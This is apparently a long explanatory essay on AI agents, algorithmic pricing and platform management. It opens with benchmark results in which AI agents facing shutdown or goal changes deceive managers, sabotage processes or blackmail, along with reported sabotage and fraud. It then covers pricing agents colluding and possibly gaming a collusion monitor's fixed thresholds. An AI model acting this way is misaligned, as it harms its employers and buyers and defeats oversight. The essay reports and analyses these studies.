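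*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 35 new scenes across seven industries, including finance, healthcare and law. In each scene, an agent gets a few routine office tasks and comes across a threat while reading its messages. The threat may be a planned shutdown, a change in its goal, or the loss of data, tools or improvements to its reasoning. The agent also finds an opportunity to respond harmfully, such as by deceiving a manager or sabotaging a process. *AM-Bench* leaves out the urgent deadlines of the original experiment and hides the threat and the opportunity in ordinary material, to make the scenes look less like tests.

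The researchers tested ten models, running the full version 875 times for each. They also repeated the scenes without the threat, without the opportunity, and without either. The table gives the percentage of runs with harmful behaviour for five of the models.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
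| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is better evidence for Anthropic's training than a zero on the company's own test, because outsiders wrote the scenarios. In 99.8 per cent of runs, the model's reasoning included the threat, the opportunity, a judgement that using the opportunity would be wrong, and an explanation of its decision. A model that can detect all this may also detect that it is being tested, so doubt remains about how it would behave outside a test.

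The high figures for Gemini can't be compared directly with the 96 per cent figure from 2025, because Zhang and colleagues count many kinds of misconduct, some much milder than blackmail. Another language model scored the responses. It agreed well with a human expert on a sample of 105, but it sometimes misread neutral phrases as malicious. The benchmark also leaves out some newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which Gomez included in her coding study.

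GPT-5.4 mini engaged in misconduct more often when it had only the opportunity than when it also faced a threat. A grievance procedure would probably do little to prevent misconduct by an agent that has no threat to object to. Limiting the assistant's access would help more, because an email assistant that can't open executives' private messages can't use them for blackmail. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misconduct nearly doubled when a threat accompanied the opportunity, so a channel for raising objections might make more difference for that model.

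Aengus Lynch, the original experiment's lead author, returned to the subject in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four further failures in leading models acting as autonomous agents: they sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. A score of zero on the blackmail test therefore doesn't mean that an agent will accept its operator's decisions in other situations.

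### Telling models how to disagree

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the model should behave, contains something close to a grievance procedure. Claude may raise concerns in the conversation, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It may also report a concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority has allowed it. The document rules out deception, sabotage and resistance to shutdown or retraining. Under these rules, the assistant at Summit Bridge could have told Johnson that the new strategy contradicted its instructions, but would then have had to leave the decision to the firm.

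Anthropic has also changed what replacement involves. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so a retired model could run again. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences about future models, but not to act on those preferences. Gomez's channel offered more because it guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Some legal scholars would go further and give AI systems enforceable rights as an alternative to resistance.

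OpenAI has proposed using training to address a related problem. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said one cause was difficult tasks "without a safe exit." Gomez reports that OpenAI wants to reward agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

A firm that rents its assistant from a developer can't change the model's training, but it can add a reporting tool and a page of policy, as Gomez did, and limit which mailboxes the assistant can read. Someone with the authority to postpone the replacement also needs to read the reports.

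## Pricing programs and the people who pay

A pricing program can do exactly what the seller using it wants and still harm buyers, unlike the assistant at Summit Bridge, which acted against its employer. Sellers want high prices and buyers want low ones, but competition limits this conflict because a seller who charges too much loses customers to rivals. Sellers can escape competition by agreeing to keep prices up, which antitrust law forbids. In simulations, programs told only to maximise profit have learned to keep prices high without any such agreement.

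### Two firms and their customers

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit. Each firm chooses how many units to make, and the product sells for 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output. Economists call this Cournot competition, after the Frenchman who described it in 1838.

A firm that makes *q* units while its rival makes *r* earns *q* × (90 − *q* − *r*), which is highest when *q* = (90 − *r*) ÷ 2. In the game's Nash equilibrium, both firms follow this rule, so each makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 30 × 30 = 900.

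Buyers gain too, because most of them would have paid more than the price of 40. The keenest buyer would have paid almost 100 and the last one just 40, so the average gain is 30 per unit, or 1,800 across all 60 units. Economists call this total the buyers' surplus.

A single owner of both firms would make only 45 units and sell them at 55. If the two firms collude, they can copy this by making 22.5 units each.

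| | Competing | Colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Units per firm | 30 | 22.5 |
| Price | 40 | 55 |
| Profit per firm | 900 | 1,012.5 |
| Buyers' surplus | 1,800 | 1,012.5 |

Collusion costs the buyers 787.5 but raises the two firms' combined profit by only 225. The other 562.5 is lost because the firms make 15 fewer units, which buyers would have paid more for than they cost to make.

Each firm is also tempted to cheat. If its rival makes 22.5 units, a firm earns the most by making (90 − 22.5) ÷ 2 = 33.75 units. The price is then 43.75, and the cheating firm earns about 1,139, or 127 more than if it had also made 22.5 units, while its rival's profit drops to 759. The firms are in the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as Ada and Bo with their restaurant tables, except that here the public benefits when cooperation fails.

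If the firms compete only once, the temptation to cheat should break up the collusion. If they compete every day and remember what happened, the rival can respond to cheating by going back to 30 units. The cheating firm then earns 900 instead of 1,012.5 for as long as the retaliation lasts. Two rounds of retaliation cost it 225, more than the 127 it gained, so a patient firm does not cheat even if nobody has promised anything.

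An authority can use fines to remove the gain from collusion. Each firm earns 112.5 more per round by colluding than by competing (1,012.5 − 900). If the authority detects collusion with probability *p* in each round and fines each firm *S*, colluding is no longer more profitable once *p* × *S* reaches 112.5. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine must be at least 450.

### Programs that punish price cuts

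*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies pricing programs that learned to collude on their own. Earlier experiments had produced high prices, but the four economists argued that high prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program may have failed to find the best price. They looked for a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable.

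Their programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates how much profit every possible price will eventually bring, given the prices both firms charged last time. With 15 possible prices and two firms there are 225 situations, so the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program corrects one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

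In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15, so each new experience made up 15 per cent of the updated estimate. The discount factor δ was 0.95, so future profit counted almost as much as present profit. The programs picked prices at random at first, then relied more and more on the table. They had no prior information about the market and could not communicate with one another.

The economists measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0 per cent, for competition, to 100 per cent, for perfect collusion. Across all the learning settings they tried, the programs averaged between 70 and 90 per cent. A firm in the worked example would be at 80 per cent if it earned 990.

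To see what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and in most cases both returned to the old price within five to seven rounds. When the shared price was 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 however small the original cut had been. More than 95 per cent of the forced cuts lost money overall.

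Programs without a memory, which cannot punish rivals, learned to set almost competitive prices, as did programs that gave little weight to future profit. This is good evidence that punishment sustained the other programs' high prices and that those programs hadn't reached them by chance.

Adding competitors only partly reduced collusion among the programs, which reached 85 per cent of the collusive gain with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. In early laboratory experiments, human sellers almost never colluded without communicating once there were four of them, although some later experiments found that they could.

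The weak point was that the programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, or more than a year and a half at one price change a minute. Prices began to rise well before that, but few shopkeepers would let a program experiment at their expense for so long.

### Language models need less time

A language model is already trained when a shop starts to use it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and kept notes for the next round. The researchers told each agent, in everyday language, to maximise the user's long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or say that the competitor was a program.

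The researchers ran the agent 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One included a warning not to do anything that would "undermine profitability". The other included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to the maximum. A shopkeeper who wrote either sentence would probably not expect it to affect how hard the shop competed.

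The agents' notes gave a clue to the cause, since nearly every mention of a price war was about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues then rewound the simulation to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by about 5 per cent of the full collusive markup, and one about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The notes therefore influence prices, though one sentence has only a modest effect.

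The evidence of punishment is weaker than for Q-learning. When a competitor lowered its price by 1, agents with the first instructions lowered theirs by only about 0.10 in the next round, and those with the second by 0.02. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion more broadly, as any outcome above competitive levels that learning programs reach without people designing it. Some of what they measured may therefore be weak competition without punishment. Buyers pay the same either way, but an agent that competes weakly may need only better instructions, whereas one that punishes its rivals also discourages them from cutting their prices.

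But better instructions are not easy to write. In theory, impatient firms find it harder to collude, so the researchers told some agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often.

The behaviour persists in newer models. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the collusive price of 1.92. The agents' profit was about 43 per cent on the scale used for the Q-learning programs. This was roughly half of what those programs achieved, but the agents reached it in 300 rounds instead of hundreds of thousands.

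*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that such studies typically use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, whereas real firms have different models, instructions and information. Fish and colleagues did test one such difference by giving each firm a different version of the instructions. Both firms' prices stayed above the competitive level, but the agent with the reminder about undercutting charged less and earned more. Sellers who notice this have a reason to rewrite their instructions, which might slowly restore competition.

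In these experiments the agents could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues also cite a test by Andon Labs, the company behind Project Vend's shop, in which models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.

### A public graph of rules and penalties

In these markets each agent does what its own firm wants, so training it to be more loyal would not help the buyers. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety work should also cover the setting in which agents operate. They want to make good behaviour the most profitable choice there, whatever the agents' internal goals. Their central tool, the governance graph, is one of several designs for governing whole populations of agents.

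A governance graph is a public document that a computer can also read. It lists the states an agent can be in, what moves it from one state to another, and the penalties each state carries. In the version for markets, a firm starts as "active". If a monitor finds signs of collusion, the firm gets a warning, then fines, then a suspension during which it may not sell anything. A firm that behaves well can return to "active" when a penalty runs out or when it has earned credits that reduce its fines. These graduated sanctions resemble those Ostrom described, and the rules follow a format she helped devise in 1995.

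Two programs separate from the agents, the Oracle and the Controller, apply the graph. The Oracle checks the market's public figures against fixed thresholds. It doesn't use a language model, so no agent can persuade it as the journalists persuaded Claudius. The Controller imposes only the penalties the graph provides for and records each step in a log that nobody can alter.

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in simulated Cournot markets, in a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*. Two firms sold two products, and each firm's agent chose how much of each to make. In an earlier experiment, similar agents had divided the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product.

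The Oracle therefore monitors how concentrated each product's sales are by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Two equal firms give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.68 and a monopoly gives 1. A firm can get relief from its penalties only if this number is 0.65 or lower. The Oracle also checks whether each firm specialises and whether the firms change their output together.

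The fines were 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. In the worked example, 35 per cent of a colluding firm's profit is about 354, so the monitor would have to catch the firm in roughly one round out of three to remove the gain of 112.5. At 100 per cent, one round in nine is enough. In the experiment, the first penalty or warning took effect around the fifth round on average, so fines also have to offset the gains from the rounds before it.

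### Three ways to govern the same market

The researchers ran three versions of the market: one without rules, one with a written prohibition in the agents' instructions, and one with the graph. The prohibition covered coordinating output with competitors, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices. It included a warning that the agents might be monitored but set no penalties. Each version ran 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash competing against copies of themselves and against each other. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far each market had moved from competitive market shares towards a division between the firms.

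| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference overall, and a pair of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with it than without it. The graph lowered the average score in all six combinations of models. Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model, which weakens the objection that collusion depends on identical agents.

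The threat alone wasn't enough, because 81 of the 90 markets under the graph had at least one warning or penalty. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions don't reliably bind agents under pressure to make a profit, while enforced consequences can. But the agents under the graph also received a notice every round that gave their status and advised them to diversify across products. A version with these notices but no fines would have shown how much of the improvement came from the advice.

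The monitor's signals also overlap with the score, since both depend on concentration and specialisation. An agent that learns to pass the monitor's checks will therefore score well almost automatically. In the worked example with one product, the two firms have equal shares whether they make 30 units each or 22.5, so the concentration measure is 0.5 in both cases. But buyers pay 40 when each firm makes 30 units and 55 when each makes 22.5. The researchers acknowledge that firms could learn to get around fixed thresholds.

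### Markets without real buyers

All these simulations replace buyers with a formula that turns prices into sales, or output into prices. These buyers can't complain, share information or sue. The simplification lets experimenters know the competitive outcome exactly and run the same market with and without a rule, which no court can do. The results are therefore good evidence about how agents respond to rules and penalties in a market of this kind.

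The test's results are weaker evidence that the graph would help buyers. The main ones measure market shares and profits, not prices, and prices aren't always high in a divided market. In the earlier experiment that the test builds on, each product's price was 100 − Q/2, and every firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50. Competing firms would have charged about 63. Agents often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms did this, each favoring a different product, both products would sell at 57.50, so buyers would pay less than under ordinary competition.

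Suspensions can also harm buyers. If the authority in the worked example suspends one of the two firms, the other becomes the only seller and charges 55, the same price as when they colluded. A real market would bring further problems, such as new firms, secret discounts and operators who replace a fined agent with a new one under another name.

### Rents and shared software

The best-known legal dispute about pricing programs concerns RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* explains that landlords enter their rents and occupancy, and that tenants allege the recommendations also drew on confidential figures from competing landlords. One supplier connected these competitors, whereas each firm in the simulations had its own agent and only the market connected them.

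The tenants' law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), summarise the case as accusing the defendants of conspiring to fix rents and exchanging sensitive information. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers. They deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether the accusations are true. They have also agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

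The claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) quotes a legal expert who called the settlement "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025* reports that about $221.7 million of the settlement will remain after lawyers' fees and other deductions, before administration costs. If a million renters claim a share, the average payment will be about $220. The plan for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500, even 2 per cent is $30 a month, so $220 would cover just over seven months of overcharges in a seven-year period. If the estimates are right, the settlement alone would not have made the conduct unprofitable. But nobody has proved them in court, and a settlement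 also reflects the tenants' risk of losing.

Governments have sued as well. In May 2026 a federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under the terms the department announced in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, may train its models on competitors' confidential data only if it is at least a year old, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The property manager Willow Bridge settled in the same lawsuit, and the District of Columbia has reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords.

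### Why the law looks for an agreement

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Charging a high price is not in itself an offence, nor is watching a competitor's prices and matching them. One practical reason is that a court can order competitors to stop meeting or sharing data, but it can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road.

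This approach worked reasonably well when people usually had to talk to each other to keep prices high, because talking leaves witnesses and emails. The Q-learning programs colluded without communicating, and Calvano and colleagues point out that a policy aimed at explicit agreements would miss this kind of collusion. Fish and colleagues add that the sellers may be acting in good faith. A merchant might even ask the model whether it would collude and be firmly assured that it wouldn't, as Fish and colleagues were when they asked ChatGPT.

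Prosecutors don't accept a company's failure to understand its pricing software as a full answer. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But that failure doesn't prove that the company conspired with anyone.

The RealPage cases fit the law better because they involve a common supplier and an alleged exchange of data. But landlords can use the same software without agreeing on anything. As Realtid notes, a rent isn't unlawful just because an algorithm suggested it. Shared tools can also be efficient. A landlord who misjudges demand leaves flats empty, and with a good forecast, the landlord would know to lower the rent. Small landlords may only be able to afford such forecasts by sharing the cost.

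In the worked example, a shared tool cuts each firm's unit cost from 10 to 4. If the firms still compete, the price falls from 40 to 36 and everyone gains. If the tool also leads them to collude, the price rises to 52. Colluding firms would charge 50 even if their costs were zero, so no saving in this market is large enough to compensate buyers for the loss of competition. The defence therefore depends on whether the tool coordinates the firms' decisions.

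Two states have tried to draw that line in statutes. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or pressuring someone else to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the companies.

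New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies only to rented homes. It covers software that collects data such as rents from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly bases rents on these recommendations counts as having agreed not to compete, so tenants don't need to show that landlords made a deal. The drawback is that the law may also cover a landlord who uses the software only to avoid empty flats.

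Neither statute would clearly cover the agents in the simulations. New York's applies only to housing. Under California's, two shops whose agents run on the same language model and track each other's prices might be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would probably not be breaking the law without a conspiracy or pressure.

The governance graph avoids this gap because it penalises results, whether or not anyone agreed to them. But a regulator who did the same in a real market would have to know what the competitive result would be. In the worked example, a price of 55 is a sign of collusion only because each unit costs 10. If the unit cost were 32.5, two competing firms would also charge 55.

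## Platform workers and automated managers

Platforms such as Uber, Bolt and Deliveroo also use software to set prices, and the same software manages the workers. It assigns jobs, sets the pay for each one and determines who keeps access to the platform. About 43 million people in the European Union find work through such platforms, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

These decisions serve the firm's objective. A ride-hailing firm wants short waits for passengers, a good margin on each trip and little fraud. A driver wants decent, predictable earnings and a safe journey home. Taxi firms had this conflict long before software, and drivers complained about dispatchers who saved the airport runs for their friends. But a dispatcher could only keep track of a few dozen drivers, and they could argue with him. Software can weigh data about every driver on every trip, and the firm can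 change the software's rules for a whole country overnight.

### How the software assigns, pays and rates

Suppose two passengers order rides within seconds of each other. One driver, Marta, is two minutes from the first passenger and three from the second. Another driver, Emil, is three minutes from the first and eight from the second. If the nearest driver goes to whoever ordered first, Marta drives two minutes to the first passenger and Emil drives eight to the second, for a total of ten minutes. If the software waits a moment and assigns both orders together, it can send Marta to the second passenger and Emil to the first, for a total of six minutes.

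Uber calls its version of this "batched matching." It is better for passengers overall, and Emil saves five minutes. But if the first passenger wanted a €30 trip to the airport and the second a €7 trip across town, the swap costs Marta €23, and she has no way of knowing it happened.

Under upfront pricing, the platform quotes a fare to the passenger and a payment to the driver before the trip. If the passenger pays €20 and the driver gets €15, the platform keeps €5. If software predicts that the driver would accept €13, it could offer that instead and raise the platform's share to €7 without changing the fare.

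Passengers' ratings and a ride-hailing company's fraud checks can affect whether a driver can keep working. One such company, Ola, gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of a court case about them. Platforms call blocking an account "deactivation". The driver loses access to all further work without a notice period.

Waiting time is a more ordinary source of conflict. A platform benefits from having many idle drivers nearby, and if it pays only for trips, their waiting costs it nothing. Workers in a dozen countries and the United States told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. A driver who earns €20 an hour on trips but spends 40 per cent of working hours waiting earns €12 an hour overall, before fuel.

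Bonuses can also work against safety. A bonus for finishing 20 deliveries by midnight helps the platform on a busy evening but pays a tired rider to keep working. Some workers told Human Rights Watch that bonuses and ratings had pushed them to accept unsafe orders. The organisation also cites a 2026 study by the Technical University of Dresden in which German delivery riders averaged nearly one traffic accident a year. Neither finding separates the software's effect from that of low pay or bad roads.

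### What happened to drivers' pay

The best independent evidence on pay comes from Britain, where Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which varies pay and fares from trip to trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers before and after the change. Afterwards the drivers earned less, waited longer for jobs and found their pay harder to predict, while Uber's share of the fares rose. Drivers and union organisers helped with the study, and drivers who volunteer their records may be unhappier than most. But the records came from Uber, which makes them more reliable than drivers' memories.

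WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, the foundation accuses Uber of unlawfully using drivers' personal data to set pay and allocate rides automatically. It hired the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses, using records of completed trips that drivers had obtained by requesting their data.

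Oxera's preliminary analysis estimates that 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers in the data ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the United Kingdom, it found losses for 66.7 per cent, averaging £5,337. These are a claimant's figures, and the averages cover only the drivers who lost. The summary gives no estimate for the other 52 per cent of the Dutch drivers, some of whom may have gained.

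### Four drivers against Uber

In the best-documented dispute over deactivation, Uber sent four drivers messages saying it had closed their accounts for fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, notes that three of the messages gave no details. Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final.

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Losing an Uber account met the requirement for serious effects, so the case depended on whether Uber's decisions were based solely on automated processing.

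Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team in Kraków then examined the facts under internal protocols. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 a lower court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator reports that the court found Uber had not shown that the review was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible that a person had really been involved.

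Both courts had heard about the two employees, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what they had done. An interview is reasonable evidence because it can bring out facts the software doesn't have, such as a broken phone or a passenger who kept cancelling. It doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change the decision.

The drivers also wanted to know how Uber had reached its decisions. Uber refused to tell them, saying the information contained trade secrets and would help people evade its fraud checks. The court ruled that these reasons did not justify withholding everything. In related rulings on the same day, it found largely for other Uber and Ola drivers. *The Netherlands* (Lomas, 2023) reported the outcome as a major win over opaque management by algorithm. The automated decisions at issue included ride assignments, prices, fraud scores and deactivation.

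The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber's explanation to one driver did satisfy the court for the time being. Uber told him that an automated rule had compared his completed rides with the cancelled rides for which he collected a fee, and that he had too many of those cancelled rides in a short period. A driver can check such an explanation against his own records.

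In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions*, a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says the Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. Uber disputes part of this, maintaining that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber also says it deactivated only 126 European drivers for low ratings in 2021, as Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* reports. Drivers can't settle such a disagreement from outside the company, because a message from a person looks the same on a phone as one from a program.

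### Does a reviewer correct the machine?

European law relies heavily on human review, so it matters whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists call the tendency to give too much weight to a machine's advice automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people carry out a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert its users to problems, they missed more of them than people working without it. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted other instruments they had learned were fully reliable.

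More recent evidence is mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to help when the people were better at the task than the system was. None of this research tested risk teams deciding on drivers' accounts, but it suggests that a reviewer needs information the software lacks, and a suspended driver is the obvious source of it.

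Suppose a platform has 10,000 drivers, of whom 100 commit fraud. The software catches 90 of them but also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest drivers, or 2 per cent. More than two thirds of the 288 flagged drivers are therefore innocent, even though the software correctly clears 98 per cent of honest drivers.

| Type of review | Honest drivers cleared | Honest drivers suspended | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
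| Two minutes with the software's data, clearing 5% of honest drivers | 10 | 188 | 9.6 hours |
| Twenty minutes with a call to the driver, clearing 80% | 158 | 40 | 96 hours |

Both platforms can claim that a human reviewed every case. Calls take ten times as long, so a firm that only has to show that somebody looked will prefer the quicker review. Calls will also let some fraudsters talk their way out, much as customers talked Claudius into discounts.

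The share of decisions that reviewers overturn isn't enough to judge their work. A low share could mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers approve everything. A platform could tell which is true by mixing in cases where it already knows the driver is innocent and counting how many the reviewers clear.

### A suspended driver under the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than the GDPR in setting out what must happen when a platform blocks someone. Like other EU directives, it takes effect mainly through the national laws that member states pass to apply it. Under the final text (Council of the EU, 2024), most of its rights concerning automated decisions apply to self-employed people as well as employees.

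Suppose Marta drives in a country that has passed such a law. By her first working day, the platform must give her a short written explanation of the systems that monitor her and make decisions about her. The explanation must cover the main factors in those decisions, their relative importance and the grounds for suspending an account. She can ask for a more detailed version at any time.

When a platform's software flags a worker for collecting too many cancellation fees, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate her account. The platform must send her written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect and give her access to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts with her.

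Marta or a representative acting for her can then ask for a review. The platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision", or compensate her if correction is impossible.

The two deadlines can conflict. If the platform suspends Marta on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, it has until 24 March to answer. On a literal reading, however, it had to correct a wrongful suspension by 15 March. National laws could resolve this by setting a single date. Malta's rules are already stricter about the reply, which is due within one week, or two weeks for a small firm, according to its employment relations department, DIER.

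The platform reviews its own decision, and the directive doesn't require it to let Marta work in the meantime. Gomez's fictional reporting channel for AI assistants, by contrast, offered an independent review and a pause. If Marta normally earns €600 a week, two weeks without work cost her €1,200. She can seek compensation through an impartial procedure, and a court can order the platform to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential.

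The directive addresses some of the reasons reviewers defer to software. The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Without that protection, an employee who reinstated many drivers might seem too lenient. But the rule that a human must decide doesn't oblige that person to hear Marta first, the step the Amsterdam court had found missing. A platform might comply with this rule by having an employee approve suspensions one after another, though it could still lose a case under the GDPR.

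Other rules cover the system as a whole. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how its automated decisions affect people. It must also consult the representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated decision system. They may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one if the cost is proportionate. An expert could test whether the fraud rule flags too many honest drivers, which Marta can't discover from her own case.

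The platform must also give workers a way to contact one another privately, and it may not monitor their conversations. Drivers rarely meet at a workplace, so they may otherwise never learn that fifty colleagues received the same message. The review procedure does not cover people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation on online platforms, so it could exclude some self-employed people.

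### The platforms' objections

Uber's concern about fraud is legitimate. If drivers know that the software flags anyone who collects a fee on 30 per cent of rides, a dishonest driver can stop at 29. The directive requires platforms to disclose the main factors and their relative importance, but not necessarily the exact threshold. A driver could then understand the accusation without learning exactly how to avoid being flagged again.

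The requirement for a human decision could also cause delays. If someone steals a driver's account at three in the morning and starts picking up passengers, the platform has good reason to block the account at once. But the directive requires a person on duty to do this, which is easier for Uber than for a small delivery firm. An exception for short emergency blocks might help, but the Dutch fine was partly about suspensions that Uber described as brief.

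Platforms object most strongly to treating their workers as employees. The directive requires member states to presume that people are employees when a platform directs and controls their work, though the platform can try to prove otherwise. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify about one in five of their workers as self-employed. Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*, written by employers' lawyers, warns of a wave of claims and notes that each country largely sets its own detailed criteria. According to Eurofound (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused in January 2026 to classify all Uber drivers as employees, in a case where some drivers supported Uber.

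Many platform workers value being able to log in whenever they like. In Estonia, about 70 per cent of them also have a salaried job, according to researcher Kaire Holts in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026). This flexibility is relevant to the debate over minimum wages and sick pay, but it doesn't count against giving workers written reasons or a review, because self-employed drivers can have both. Holts also found that platforms had lobbied heavily over the Estonian law, while workers' representatives were largely absent from the discussion.

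Estonia chose to do the minimum. dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) reports that Bolt was satisfied that its drivers would remain independent, and that the delivery company Wolt welcomed the absence of extra administrative work. The draft it describes still required a person to take part in blocking an account. The economy minister told ERR News that platforms would have the burden of proof, so that an algorithm could not take away someone's livelihood without explanation.

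### Late laws

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to apply the directive. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had applied parts of the directive. Eurofound reports that Germany had not published a draft by late September.

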